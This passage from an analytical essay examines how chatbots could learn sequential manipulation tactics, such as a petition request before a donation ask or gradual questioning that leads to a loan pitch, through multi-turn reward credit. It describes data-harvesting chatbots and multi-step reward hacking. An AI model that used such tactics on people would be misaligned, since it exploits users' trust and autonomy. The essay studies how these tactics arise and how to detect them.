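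An earlier study found the opposite, that people admitted more when the most intrusive questions came first. Its explanation was that later questions then seem less threatening, which is closer to door-in-the-face than to social penetration theory. The best order may therefore depend on the setting, and a questionnaire differs from a chat because its questions don't change based on the answers.

Themistocleous and colleagues also put a statement before each question in some versions. Statements that explained why the company wanted the information raised disclosure slightly, from 92.0% to 93.3%. Irrelevant facts, such as the number of countries where the company operated, didn't help. This makes it doubtful that receiving just any information leads people to share their own. Moon's computer, by contrast, stayed on the subject of disappointment. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing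 Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews several chatbot studies and similarly concludes that people often disclose more when a chatbot does, but that the benefits depend on whether its disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

Adam and Benlian, two of the researchers behind the bank chatbot experiment, also tested whether chatbots can collect email addresses. *From web forms to chatbots* reports a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. People were more likely to give their address when the request was conversational, and when the chatbot first gave them useful information. Giving that information was closer to a favor than to a personal disclosure, and an email address is far from the most intimate thing a person can reveal.

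### A trial with modern chat models

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of current technology in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of several chatbots built on three open-source language models. Some chatbots were ordinary, some asked openly for personal information, and some first helped with whatever the person wanted and then asked. Chatbots in a "reciprocal" group also helped before asking, but added empathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

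The reciprocal chatbots obtained more personal information than the ordinary ones, which rarely asked for any. But they obtained significantly less than the direct ones and the ones that only helped first, even though all three kinds asked about equally often. In this trial, then, adding warmth and apparent sharing to the requests reduced how much information people gave.

The reciprocal chatbots did better in other ways. People rated them as less of a privacy risk than the direct and help-first chatbots, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones. People were also less likely to lie to the reciprocal chatbots. Zhan and colleagues compared what people told the chatbots with their records on the recruitment site, and confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details. Of these people, 33 had talked to a direct or help-first chatbot and four to a reciprocal one. For somebody who wants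 accurate information and no complaints, the reciprocal approach may be the best of the three, even though it collects less information.

The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal approach made the difference, because the chatbots used empathy, reassurance and storytelling together. It also didn't compare mild-to-intimate questions with any other order, so it tested reciprocity but not escalation. It covered only single conversations, whereas *MATE* cites research in which people grew close to chatbots gradually over a longer period. A chatbot that remembers people between sessions might gain more from reciprocity than the ones in the trial did.

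### How much a chatbot should say about itself

Step size seems to matter for personal disclosure too. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students went through a scripted session with an AI counselor. In one version the counselor gave only facts, in another it recounted a painful experience that someone else had told it about, and in a third it described the experience and the feelings as its own.

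When the counselor had a machine-like picture, students felt closest to the version that told a secondhand story. Closeness averaged 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for facts alone, and was lower when the counselor claimed the pain as its own. When the counselor had a photograph of a woman, closeness generally rose with the depth of disclosure. Most chat models have no human face, so the machine-like result is probably more relevant. That result needs some caution because the researchers excluded 21 suspicious responses from the group where closeness peaked. The students also chose from prewritten replies, so the experiment measured how they felt about the counselor but not how much they would have told it.

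A chatbot can easily produce the secondhand version. Suppose someone tells a budgeting chatbot, "I'm trying to spend less." It replies, "A lot of people find late-night shopping the hardest part. Is that true for you?" They say it is, mostly after a bad day. The chatbot says this is very common and asks what has made the days bad. They mention arguments with their partner about debt. The chatbot expresses sympathy, asks how much they owe and to whom, and then recommends a loan from the company that runs it.

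If the chatbot had opened by asking people how much they owed, many would have wondered why it was asking. By the fifth message, the question follows naturally from what they have just said. The target request could be the question about debt, if the company wants the data, or the loan. A good debt adviser might well ask the same questions in the same order.

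## What separates a compliance tactic from step-by-step help

Teachers and therapists also start small and work up. In graded exposure, a treatment for phobias and other anxiety problems, a patient might look at a photograph of a spider, then stand near a live one in a jar, and eventually hold it. Each step makes the patient more willing to take the next, much as a small favor does in the foot-in-the-door tactic. A rule against small steps that lead to larger ones would prohibit good therapy, along with most tutoring and most introductions to new software.

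A sequential tactic is a series of two or more moves in which an earlier one makes a person more likely to accept a later request, in a way they would object to if they knew the whole sequence and its effect in advance. The last condition is necessary because step-by-step help can also make people more likely to accept a later request. Patients in therapy for a fear of spiders wouldn't object to learning that looking at a photograph of a spider will make them more willing to hold one, because that is why they came. But people may well feel used if they learn that a charity collects signatures because signers find it harder to refuse a request for $20.

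The definition adapts an idea from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Tarsney treats a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people away from the choices they would endorse given all the relevant public information and enough time to think. Researchers could roughly recreate those conditions with real people, which is why Tarsney prefers them to perfect knowledge or perfect rationality.

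### Four hard cases

A sleep coach starts with one easy habit, charging the phone outside the bedroom. A week later, it asks the person to get up at 6:30 every morning, including weekends, which they would have refused to do on the first day.

An email assistant spends 40 minutes helping someone set up folders and filters. It then mentions that the filters cost $8 a month.

A tutor gives number puzzles to a pupil who says they can't do algebra. After the fifth puzzle, the tutor points out that the pupil has been solving equations, and asks them to try a page of algebra.

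The fourth case is the charity chatbot, which asks for a signature and then for $20 a month.

| Case | Would the person have agreed to the last step at the start? | Is the early step useful by itself? | Did they know the last step from the start? | Does the last step serve their own goal? | Is it a sequential tactic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep coach | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Email assistant | Some people would | Yes, if the folders are free | No | Partly | Yes |
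| Algebra tutor | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Charity chatbot | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes, they want to help dogs | For most people, probably |

The sleep coach and the charity chatbot get nearly the same answers to the first four questions, but their early steps have different effects. After a week without the phone in the bedroom, people know they can change a routine, and they may sleep better. Signing a petition doesn't make $20 a month any easier to afford. The coach could still turn its good start into a tactic by saying, "You've kept this up for 14 days! Subscribe for $15 a month so you don't lose your progress."

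The email assistant is harder to judge because paying may be sensible by the time the fee comes up. Users who leave have to spend another 40 minutes setting up a different program. That is a real reason to pay, but they would have objected to getting into that position. If the assistant had mentioned the $8 fee at the start, the same 40 minutes would have been ordinary onboarding.

These verdicts are partly guesses about what people would object to, and some donors wouldn't mind how the charity got them to give. Researchers could test these guesses by describing a sequence and its effect to people who haven't been through it. People who have already given $20 are less reliable judges, since agreeing may have changed how they see themselves. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model against his standard would take thousands of hours of human work, so people will often rely on simpler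 criteria like the four in the table.

### Where each criterion fails

Asking whether someone would have agreed outright gives the wrong answer for exposure therapy. Botella, Pérez-Ara and colleagues (2016), in *In Vivo versus Augmented Reality Exposure*, treated 63 people with a phobia of cockroaches or spiders, excluding anyone who could already put a hand into a container with the animal. The 31 people who worked with live animals scored an average of 4.1 before treatment and 10.1 after a single session of up to three hours, on a scale from 0 (refusing to enter the room) to 12 (holding the animal on a postcard for more than 20 seconds). This test would classify the treatment as a tactic because it got people to do things they would have refused before the session.

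It works better to ask about the whole program. In the survey *Patient Perceptions of In Vivo Versus Virtual Reality Exposures*, 82% of participants said they were willing to have exposure therapy with the real objects or situations, even though many worried that it would make them more anxious. Most had already had some form of exposure therapy, which may have made them more willing. But full information can change what people need. Someone who knew everything about a program would have no use for a free trial, but might still advise a newcomer to take one. Tarsney therefore asks what the informed person would endorse for their actual, less informed self.

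Whether the early step is useful in itself is no more reliable a test. The petition may help stray dogs, and the chatbot can still use it to get a donation. In therapy, standing near a jar with a cockroach in it does little except prepare the patient for the next step.

Telling people where a sequence leads is probably the best of the four protections. *Adapting CBT for youth anxiety* (Kendall, Ney and colleagues, 2023) describes how therapists do this with children and teenagers. The therapist and the young person first agree on the goals at the top of a list of feared situations. The young person ranks the steps by difficulty, hears the reason for the exercises, and agrees to each task before starting it. Therapists also warn that they will ask for things the young person doesn't want to do, but won't force anything. A patient interviewed for *Trauma survivors' perceptions and experiences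 of prolonged exposure for PTSD* said that having a goal to reach was very helpful.

Disclosure alone doesn't determine whether influence is acceptable, although some definitions of manipulation depend on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people toward an objective hidden from them. But the algebra tutor also hid the objective, and few pupils would mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, which are still common examples of manipulation. Similarly, a chatbot could announce, "Please sign, and then I'll ask you for $20 a month," and signing might still make the second request harder to refuse.

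We can't always tell a compliance tactic from step-by-step help by whose goal it serves, because goals often overlap. The donor and the charity both want to help dogs, and a software company profits when a patient, honest introduction leads to a sale. A tactic can even serve only the person it is used on. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be right to do this, but it would still have been better to find another way.

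### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation could use, without settling on one definition. One feature is incentive, which exists if influencing a person in some way raises the system's training reward. In the charity exchange, the invented scores created an incentive to open with the petition only if replies also got credit for later rewards.

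An incentive to influence people proves little by itself, because a model may never learn to act on it and some such incentives are good. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of math exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. Harm is a difficult criterion to apply because people disagree about which changes are harmful and about what would have happened without the system.

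Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is more controversial. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They consider an influence that people know about to be persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Tarsney disagrees, because advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. The announced petition is a similar case, and coercion seems the wrong word for it because nobody forces the person to give $20.

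Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Without this condition, a definition could include accidents, such as a harmful reply that a model happened to try once during training. But they acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition of intent that researchers could test from behavior alone. This definition matches one based on the agent's own view of its situation only if the agent is "robustly optimal". That is a lot to assume about a chat model, because it roughly means that the model would still choose the best action if its circumstances changed.

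Tarsney's deeper objection is that a model's behavior might not fit any consistent goal, yet still push people consistently in one direction. Treating the model as if it had intentions wouldn't help then, and the people affected would be no better off because it lacked a plan. One alternative is to look at what a design does. Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that a subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping people subscribed, whether or not anyone intended this. Klenk considers influence manipulative when the aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain why the method is used, but warns that this definition could label too much generative AI as manipulative.

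It seems best to leave intent out of the definition of a sequential tactic. Counting how often a model produces a sequence can separate accidents from patterns without any claim about the model's intent. Incentives and intent are more useful for explaining how the pattern developed.

### Why sycophancy is different

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, and it can happen in a single reply. If a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, a rater who knows about business could spot the problem in that reply. In a sequential tactic, every reply can be acceptable by itself. Removing the earlier move can help tell the two apart. The praise for the business plan would be just as misleading without the earlier messages, but the $20 request would be less persuasive without the signature.

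Flattery can also be part of a tactic, as when the charity chatbot says, "Since you clearly care about these dogs". But a model that has learned to flatter people hasn't necessarily learned to prepare them for a request.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored 13 chat models separately on each of 15 manipulation strategies in four-turn conversations. One form of sycophancy was among the most common strategies, averaging above 3 out of 10. "Feint and bait", one of several strategies for advancing a hidden goal, averaged below 1. However, each extra point for feint and bait was associated with a drop in the user's resistance about 3.6 times as large as the drop for each extra point of that form of sycophancy. A chat model played the user and another judged the conversations, so this is weak evidence about people. It does suggest that a low sycophancy score wouldn't show that a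 model doesn't use sequential tactics.

### Three ways a model could acquire a tactic

Suppose a trained chatbot regularly asks users to sign a petition and then asks them for $20. It could have learned to ask for the signature because a donation tends to follow. It could also have learned the two requests separately, because raters liked each one in its own context, or copied the whole script from human text. Users would see the same conversation in all three cases.

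If the later payoff taught the model to ask for the signature, the petition reply must have received credit for the donation request. This could be a form of multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in an unwanted way through several steps, none of which is enough on its own. The best evidence would come from training two copies of a model with the same ratings, but crediting replies for later rewards in only one of them. If that copy asks for signatures much more often, the later payoff is probably the reason.

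Researchers who have only the finished model could tell it that this charity can't accept donations and see whether it still starts with the petition. Carroll and colleagues describe a related test, which checks whether a system adapts when its actions affect the world differently. If the model drops the petition, it was probably using it to prepare for the donation request, though it could also have learned that connection from human text. If the model keeps the petition, it may just be following a habit, but it could still have learned that habit because of the later benefit.

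If the model learned each reply separately, the petition should score well even with raters who never see a donation request, and cutting off credit from later replies should make little difference. This kind of training doesn't check whether signing the petition leads to more donations. To find out, researchers would have to leave out the petition in a random half of conversations and compare how many people in each half agree to give.

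Copying is the simplest route, according to Carroll and colleagues, because training text contains many examples of manipulation. A model could learn a fundraising script the way it learns the form of a cover letter. The most useful evidence here is a series of checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in its training. If the model used the script just as often before preference optimization, the script didn't come from the ratings. Retraining without such scripts would be a more direct test, but subtle manipulation is hard to filter out of the training text.

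The three origins can also combine. If a model used the script in 5% of suitable conversations before preference optimization and in 30% afterwards, it probably learned the script from text and then used it more because of the ratings. The increase alone wouldn't show whether the ratings rewarded the petition request because a donation followed or because people liked each of the two replies.

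## When a later rating rewards an earlier reply

A model can learn to ask for a signature as preparation for a donation request only if training gives the signature request some credit for what follows. In the charity example, the petition became the better choice once the discount factor γ passed about 0.43. That example assumed the $20 request always scored 0.9, but people who agree to give will probably rate the request higher than people who feel pushed, so the result should depend on how many agree.

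### A small request that costs a little now

Suppose a chatbot has two turns, and the reward for each reply is the share of people who would give it a thumbs-up. In this invented example, the chatbot can first make a small request (which scores 0.60) or give a plain answer (0.65). At turn two, it can ask for nothing (0.55) or make the target request, which scores 1 with people who accept it and 0.3 with people who refuse.

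For the acceptance rates, the example borrows Freedman and Fraser's first experiment: 52.8% after a small request and 22.2% without one. If a share *p* of people accept, the target request is worth

$$1 \cdot p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.7p$$

That comes to 0.670 after the small request and 0.455 after the plain answer. Refraining is worth 0.55, so the best second move is to ask people who have had the small request and leave the others alone. The returns from turn one are then

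$$G_{\text{small}} = 0.60 + 0.670\,\gamma \qquad\qquad G_{\text{plain}} = 0.65 + 0.55\,\gamma$$

The small request loses 0.05 immediately and gains about 0.12 one turn later, so it has a higher discounted return than the plain answer only if γ is above about 0.42. Below that, the plain answer has the higher return, even with the same ratings from the same people.

### How well the small request has to work

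If only 32% of people accepted the target request after the small one, making the target request would be worth 0.524, less than refraining. The model would do best never to make it, so the small request would lose 0.05 and gain nothing, whatever the discount factor.

Asking for money is better than not asking once the acceptance rate passes about 36%. But even with no discounting, requesting a petition signature first is worthwhile only if asking for money is then worth more than 0.60, which takes an acceptance rate of about 43%. Between 36% and 43%, a model would gain by asking for money if the person had just signed a petition, but it would not gain by requesting the signature in order to ask.

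The 52.8% comes from one of the largest foot-in-the-door effects on record. The meta-analyses suggest a smaller rise, from 40% to about 49% to 57%. At 40%, making the target request after a plain answer already has an expected rating of 0.58, so the model should make that request either way, and the small request only raises the chance of agreement. An increase of 9 percentage points adds 0.063 to the expected rating, so γ has to exceed 0.79. An increase of 17 points brings the threshold back to 0.42. With the 9-point increase, the tactic would never raise the discounted reward if raters marked the small request down by 0.07 instead of 0.05.

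The threshold also rises when the target request comes later. If the turns between the small request and the target request score the same either way, the original threshold of 0.42 rises to 0.84 when the target request comes five turns after the small one, and to 0.92 when it comes ten turns after.

Freedman and Fraser's callers made the large request of everyone they could, but a chatbot can wait for the answer to the small request and then ask only the people who agreed. Suppose again that two thirds agree to the small request and that only they would accept the large one. About 79% of them would then accept the large request. Asking only them is worth 0.75 on average, and the threshold for γ drops to about 0.25.

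Some of that gain can come from sorting people by how likely they are to agree, without persuading anyone. Suppose 35% of people would accept the target request anyway, and all of them are among the two thirds who agree to the small one. Suppose also that the small request changes nobody's mind. Making the target request to everybody gives an average of 0.545, slightly less than not making it. But 52.5% of those who agreed to the small request will accept the target request. Asking only them raises the average to 0.63, and making the small request first is worthwhile if γ is above 0.64. So training that credits earlier replies for later ratings could teach a model to open with small requests even if foot-in-the-door had no effect on people.

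### Value functions and shared scores

A discounted return is one way to credit an earlier reply for a later rating. The table shows the reward each of the two opening replies would get under several rules, using the original acceptance rates.

| What counts towards the opening reply | Small request | Plain answer | Which one gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own rating only (γ = 0) | 0.600 | 0.650 | Plain answer |
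| Discounted return, γ = 0.3 | 0.801 | 0.815 | Plain answer |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 1.203 | 1.145 | Small request |
| Full return, or its own rating plus an accurate prediction of the next (γ = 1) | 1.270 | 1.200 | Small request |
| Its own rating plus a prediction of 0.60 after either opening (γ = 1) | 1.200 | 1.250 | Plain answer |
| The average rating of the whole conversation | 0.635 | 0.600 | Small request |

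The predictions in the table come from a learned value function, a model that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given point in a conversation. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains one alongside the policy. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on how to assign credit when training language models, gives the usual formula. With *V*(*h*) for the predicted value of a history *h*, the credit for turn *t* is

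$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Each δ measures how much better a turn went than the value function predicted. The setting λ, from 0 to 1, controls how much the credit depends on actual later ratings. At 0, an opening reply gets its own rating plus the predicted value of the situation it led to, and at 1, the later ratings replace that prediction.

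If γ = 1 and the model uses the two openings equally often, an accurate value function predicts 1.235 at the start, so the small request earns +0.035 on average and the plain answer −0.035. But if the value function hasn't learned that the small request makes any difference and predicts 0.60 after either opening, the plain answer earns more when λ = 0. Training then doesn't reward the tactic, even though γ = 1 gives later ratings full weight, because the value function's prediction is wrong.

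Many developers avoid value functions because they are hard to train. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind the comparisons among 16 replies described earlier, can also compare whole conversations, giving every reply in a conversation the same credit. Suppose a group contains two conversations with the small request, one ending in acceptance (total rating 1.60) and one in refusal (0.90), and two with the plain answer (1.20 each). The average is 1.225, so the small request gets +0.375 in the first conversation and −0.325 in the second, while the plain answer gets −0.025 in both. The two large updates to the small request nearly cancel out, leaving it only slightly ahead of the plain answer.

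For an opening reply, a shared total works on average like an undiscounted return, since everything else in the conversation comes later. If conversations differ in length, it matters whether the developer adds up the ratings or averages them. When the plain answer solves the problem and the person leaves, that conversation totals 0.65, against 1.27 for the one with the small request, but the plain answer has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.635. Adding up ratings that are never negative rewards a model for keeping people talking, whether or not it uses a tactic.

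### Rating one reply at a time doesn't make training short-sighted

All of these rules use the same per-turn ratings. A developer chooses how to collect judgments and, separately, how far each judgment counts towards earlier replies. Collecting preferences between whole conversations is another way to credit early replies for later success, but it isn't necessary.

The ratings have to be comparable across conversations, which pairwise comparisons don't ensure. If a reward model scored every reply after a small request 0.07 too low, the advantage of the small request would disappear even at γ = 1. An error in the other direction could reward a small request that has no effect.

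Conversely, training can process one reply at a time and still account for later turns. In work done at Meta, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, *Iterative Policy Optimization*) trained a model to predict the return of a candidate reply from logged conversations. They then used it as the reward model in ordinary single-reply training with GRPO. In the two-turn example with no discounting, the trainer would receive a score of 1.27 for the small request and 1.20 for the plain answer. These scores already include the effect of the later turn, but the trainer would use them as if a rater had assigned them.

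Jiang and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. Suppose that, at every point in every conversation, the new policy's reply has at least as high an expected return as the old policy's reply would, if the old policy generated all later replies. Then the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. In practice, the predictions are imperfect, which weakens the guarantee.

This approach also doesn't need simulated users. A company can release a chatbot in an A/B test for days or weeks, log what happens, retrain the model and release it again. Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking outcomes such as purchases. Such a system would learn from how real people respond to a small request, which is the information the tactic depends on.

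To tell whether a training system is short-sighted, an inspector therefore needs to know what the reward predicts, as well as whether the system updates on one reply at a time. A short-sighted update removes the incentive to set up later rewards only if the score for the current reply doesn't already reflect them. This condition matters for MONA, a training method designed to optimize one step at a time.

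### How current methods assign credit

Developers have ordinary reasons to reward replies for their later effects, such as teaching a chatbot to ask for details before it answers. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and evaluating the results for task success, length and interactivity. Simulating zero future turns gives the usual immediate reward, and simulating one to three generally worked better. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

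Wu and colleagues also used these scores to choose the preferred reply in pairs for direct preference optimization, a method that would normally learn only from a judgment of the reply itself. In the two-turn example, simulating one turn would be enough to show the benefit of the small request, if the simulated user responds as people do. If the simulator accepted the target request 22.2% of the time whatever came before, training would teach the model to give the plain answer. A simulator that was too easy to persuade could teach the model a tactic that fails on people.

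Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, set the discount factor to 1 because conversations are short and finite. They found a learned value function hard to rely on because people with the same goal can reply in very different ways, so they trained a second model on final outcomes to estimate each turn's contribution. In one math-tutoring conversation, an early reply that cleared up an ambiguity received the highest score from the 20th training step onward. If the final outcome were a donation, the same procedure could give the highest score to an earlier request to sign a petition.

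Other methods combine separate rewards for each turn. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: a reward for the final outcome only, a single reward at the end that adds the intermediate rewards to the outcome reward, and rewards delivered at each turn. The last two have the same total, so both train the model to maximize the same thing.

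They still produced different results. In one experiment, a model searched Wikipedia at turn one and answered a trivia question at turn two. Trained with GRPO on the final answer alone, it made no successful searches and got no answers right. It got 33% right with a single total at the end and 50% with separate credit for each turn. The search is useful only because it makes the answer possible, much as the small request in the example is useful only because of the later one. All three versions could pass credit back to the first step, but the model learned that step much better when the step also had its own reward.

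In a second set of experiments, Wei and colleagues split conversations into separate turns and trained models on each turn as an independent example. These models often earned high intermediate rewards but still gave poor final answers. When each turn had its own reward, the version trained on isolated turns averaged 29% correct across seven sets of questions, compared with 45% for the version in which later rewards could affect earlier turns.

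*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of credit for emotional-support conversations. Each reply's credit has one part for the immediate improvement in a simulated user's state and another for the discounted sum of improvements from that turn on. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on the paper's main benchmark from 68.9 to 84.2, while GRPO with one shared score reached 73.6. In the two-turn example, weighting the two parts equally would halve the influence of the later rating and raise the threshold for γ from 0.42 to about 0.84, ignoring the method's rescaling of each part.

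Adding separate rewards for each turn can also work against preparatory moves. *EIBench* raises the shared outcome score for turns whose own reward is above the conversation's average and lowers it for turns below. In the paper's tests, the trained model scored +22.4 with this adjustment and −4.9 without it, where 0 means that the simulated user ended up no better or worse off. But in the two-turn example, the small request usually earns a lower reward than the other turn in a successful conversation, so its score is lowered. If the shared score and the turn-specific part count equally, the plain answer scores slightly higher than the small request.

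More precise credit assignment can make sequential tactics more or less likely, depending on what the reward measures. A turn-specific reward that measures immediate effects gives the setup less credit, while one that estimates a turn's contribution to the final outcome can give it more. *VETTA* (2026), a recent method for models that act over many turns, trains one value model to estimate credit both for whole replies and for the individual tokens within them. With accurate estimates, a method like this could detect a payoff that would be too noisy to detect with one shared score.

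### What far-sighted training has produced so far

Jiang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing short-sighted and far-sighted training in conversations. They trained a small model to negotiate with another model in six settings, using four rounds of 400 conversations each. The far-sighted version used a discount factor of 0.9 across turns, and the short-sighted version used 0.

| Negotiation | Before training | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
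|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a pool of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The numbers are average discounted rewards on new negotiations. Each trained result comes from only three runs, so the small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that far-sighted credit matters more when negotiators can trade off several issues, though short-sighted training still produced a good part of the improvement.

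The far-sighted models also changed how they bargained when dividing books, hats and balls and when negotiating a job offer. They revealed their own priorities less often, made more use of what the partner had revealed, and conceded minor issues in exchange for important ones. The training did not reward these moves directly. Drawing out information while giving less away partly resembles staged disclosure, although people in a negotiation usually expect it. The experiments show that rewards at the end of a conversation can teach a model strategies that span several turns. But the reward was the value of the deal, not a human rating, and the partner was another chat model.

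Baldo and colleagues used something closer to human ratings in their multi-turn counseling runs. The reward-model score kept rising while the quality of the counseling eventually fell, as it had in single-reply training. Some of the bad habits were also the same, such as asking several questions at once. This is only weak evidence that pooled ratings don't produce sequential tactics. The penalties were based on repeated problems that another model found, and a judge then checked each reply for those problems, so the process could easily have missed a pattern made up of individually harmless replies.

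### Exploration and noise

Training can't reward a sequence the model never produces. Suppose that before training, the model makes the small request in 2% of conversations and follows it with the target request in 5% of those. The full sequence then appears in one conversation in a thousand.

Small requests that the model doesn't follow with the target request lower the tactic's average return. Even with no discounting, a small request beats the plain answer only if the model follows it with the target request more than about 42% of the time. If the model does so 5% of the time, the small request returns about 1.16, compared with 1.20 for the plain answer, so training makes small requests rarer. The model first has to learn to make the target request after a small one. It can learn this because making the target request at that point immediately scores higher than not making it, but it may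 stop making small requests before it has had enough practice. A model that has already learned a fundraising script from its training text doesn't have this problem.

Jiang and colleagues describe similar limits. If a deployed model nearly always responds in the same way, the logs contain too little information to predict the return from other responses. They suggest having the model vary its tone, length and use of emoji while developers collect data. They add that a negotiator that almost always walks away at the start gets no useful reward. Direct preference optimization usually explores even less because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, call the method's credit assignment "inherently myopic" when developers apply it step by step.

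Noise is a separate obstacle. If each rating is a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, reliably telling the two openings apart by their total ratings takes about 1,500 conversations with each. Adding ten turns whose ratings are unrelated to the choice raises this to about 9,300. With the more typical increase in acceptance from 40% to 49%, even the two-turn version takes about 44,000 conversations with each opening. Training can change a model before the difference in ratings is statistically significant, but with too little data it may push the model in the wrong direction.

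Zhang estimates that with a pass-or-fail reward shared across 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. Trying several replies from the same point in a conversation and comparing what follows could help, but Wei and colleagues point out that the number of conversations needed grows exponentially with the number of turns. Trying 16 replies at each of the first three turns of a four-turn conversation takes 4,096 conversations for one starting prompt.

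Logs of other people's conversations are easier to get but can mislead. Zhang proves that if a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether the action helped or hurt. For example, a human fundraiser might ask for signatures mainly from people who sound friendly on the phone. A model would then be trained on transcripts in which donations follow signatures, even if the friendly people would have donated anyway.

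## How the pattern can form when each reply is rewarded only for itself

If a developer credits each reply only with its own rating, a reply that asks for a signature gets no credit for a later donation. The sequence can still become common in at least seven ways, separately or together. Some produce a planned sequence, in which the small request becomes more common because of its effect on what comes later, even if the foresight comes from a rater or a label and not from the model. Others produce an unplanned sequence, in which each request becomes more common for its own reasons and the two happen to fit together.

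### Learning the second half on its own

In the two-turn example, if the model has already made a small request, making the target request scores higher than refraining (0.670 to 0.55). If it has given a plain answer instead, the target request scores lower (0.455 to 0.55). Short-sighted training can teach the model this difference because it only has to compare replies to the same history. The difference is larger if the model takes account of the person's answer. If only the two thirds who agree to the small request would accept the target request, making it scores about 0.85 after a yes and 0.30 after a no. The model can therefore learn to ask for money only after a yes, which is half of the foot-in-the-door tactic, even though no reply is rewarded for its effect on later turns.

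It doesn't learn the other half, because the small request scores 0.60 and the plain answer 0.65. But training rarely eliminates a reply that scores slightly worse, because a penalty usually keeps the policy close to the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and π₀ the starting model, the best policy π satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid h)}{\pi(B \mid h)} = \frac{\pi_0(A \mid h)}{\pi_0(B \mid h)} \; e^{(r(h,A) - r(h,B))/\beta}$$

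Suppose the starting model makes the small request in 20% of conversations and the target request in 5%, whatever came before. With β at 0.1, short-sighted training has these effects:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Small request | 20% | 13% |
| Target request after a small request | 5% | 15% |
| Target request after a plain answer | 5% | 2% |
| Both requests in one conversation | 1% | 2% |

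The full sequence becomes twice as common even though the small request becomes rarer. With a weaker penalty, the full sequence peaks at about 3.5% of conversations and then declines towards zero as the small request disappears.

If raters like small requests for some unrelated reason, the decline does not happen. Suppose they score the petition reply at 0.70 because it seems considerate to someone who is short of money. With β at 0.02, the model then makes both requests in about 72% of conversations, compared with about 2% if the petition scores 0.60. Separate ratings of the two replies produce this result, so the sequence is unplanned.

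Single-reply training also avoids a problem with far-sighted training, in which the model stops making small requests before it has practiced the follow-up. In single-reply training, the conversation histories come from a dataset, so the model can practice asking for a donation after another model or a person has requested and received a signature.

Some evidence suggests that reward models favor asking people things. The counseling model trained by Baldo and colleagues learned to ask several questions at once and to offer options for the person to choose from. A request like "Would you rather sign a petition or share a post?" has much the same form, though neither habit is itself a request for a favor.

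Data from real users suggest otherwise. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer at the end. Models trained to predict these thumbs therefore scored long answers higher than questions. If people treat small requests the same way, an opening request will usually score lower than a plain answer, and rewarding each reply only for itself will produce the full sequence only occasionally.

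### Raters who look ahead

A rater might like the petition reply because it seems likely to get the person involved. The rating of that one reply then includes the rater's guess about later ones.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if people rate behavior by its regret, meaning how much of the best achievable return it gave up. Knox and colleagues think this describes people's preferences better than the usual assumption that they prefer whichever stretch of behavior earned more reward. They illustrate this with two paths through a task where every step loses one point. Both paths take two steps and so lose two points, but one is the best available and the other has a regret of 4. A rule that only adds up the rewards so far can't explain why nearly everyone would choose the better path.

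If ratings reflect regret, the "reward model" has really learned the optimal advantage of each reply, which is

$$A^*(h,a) = Q^*(h,a) - V^*(h)$$

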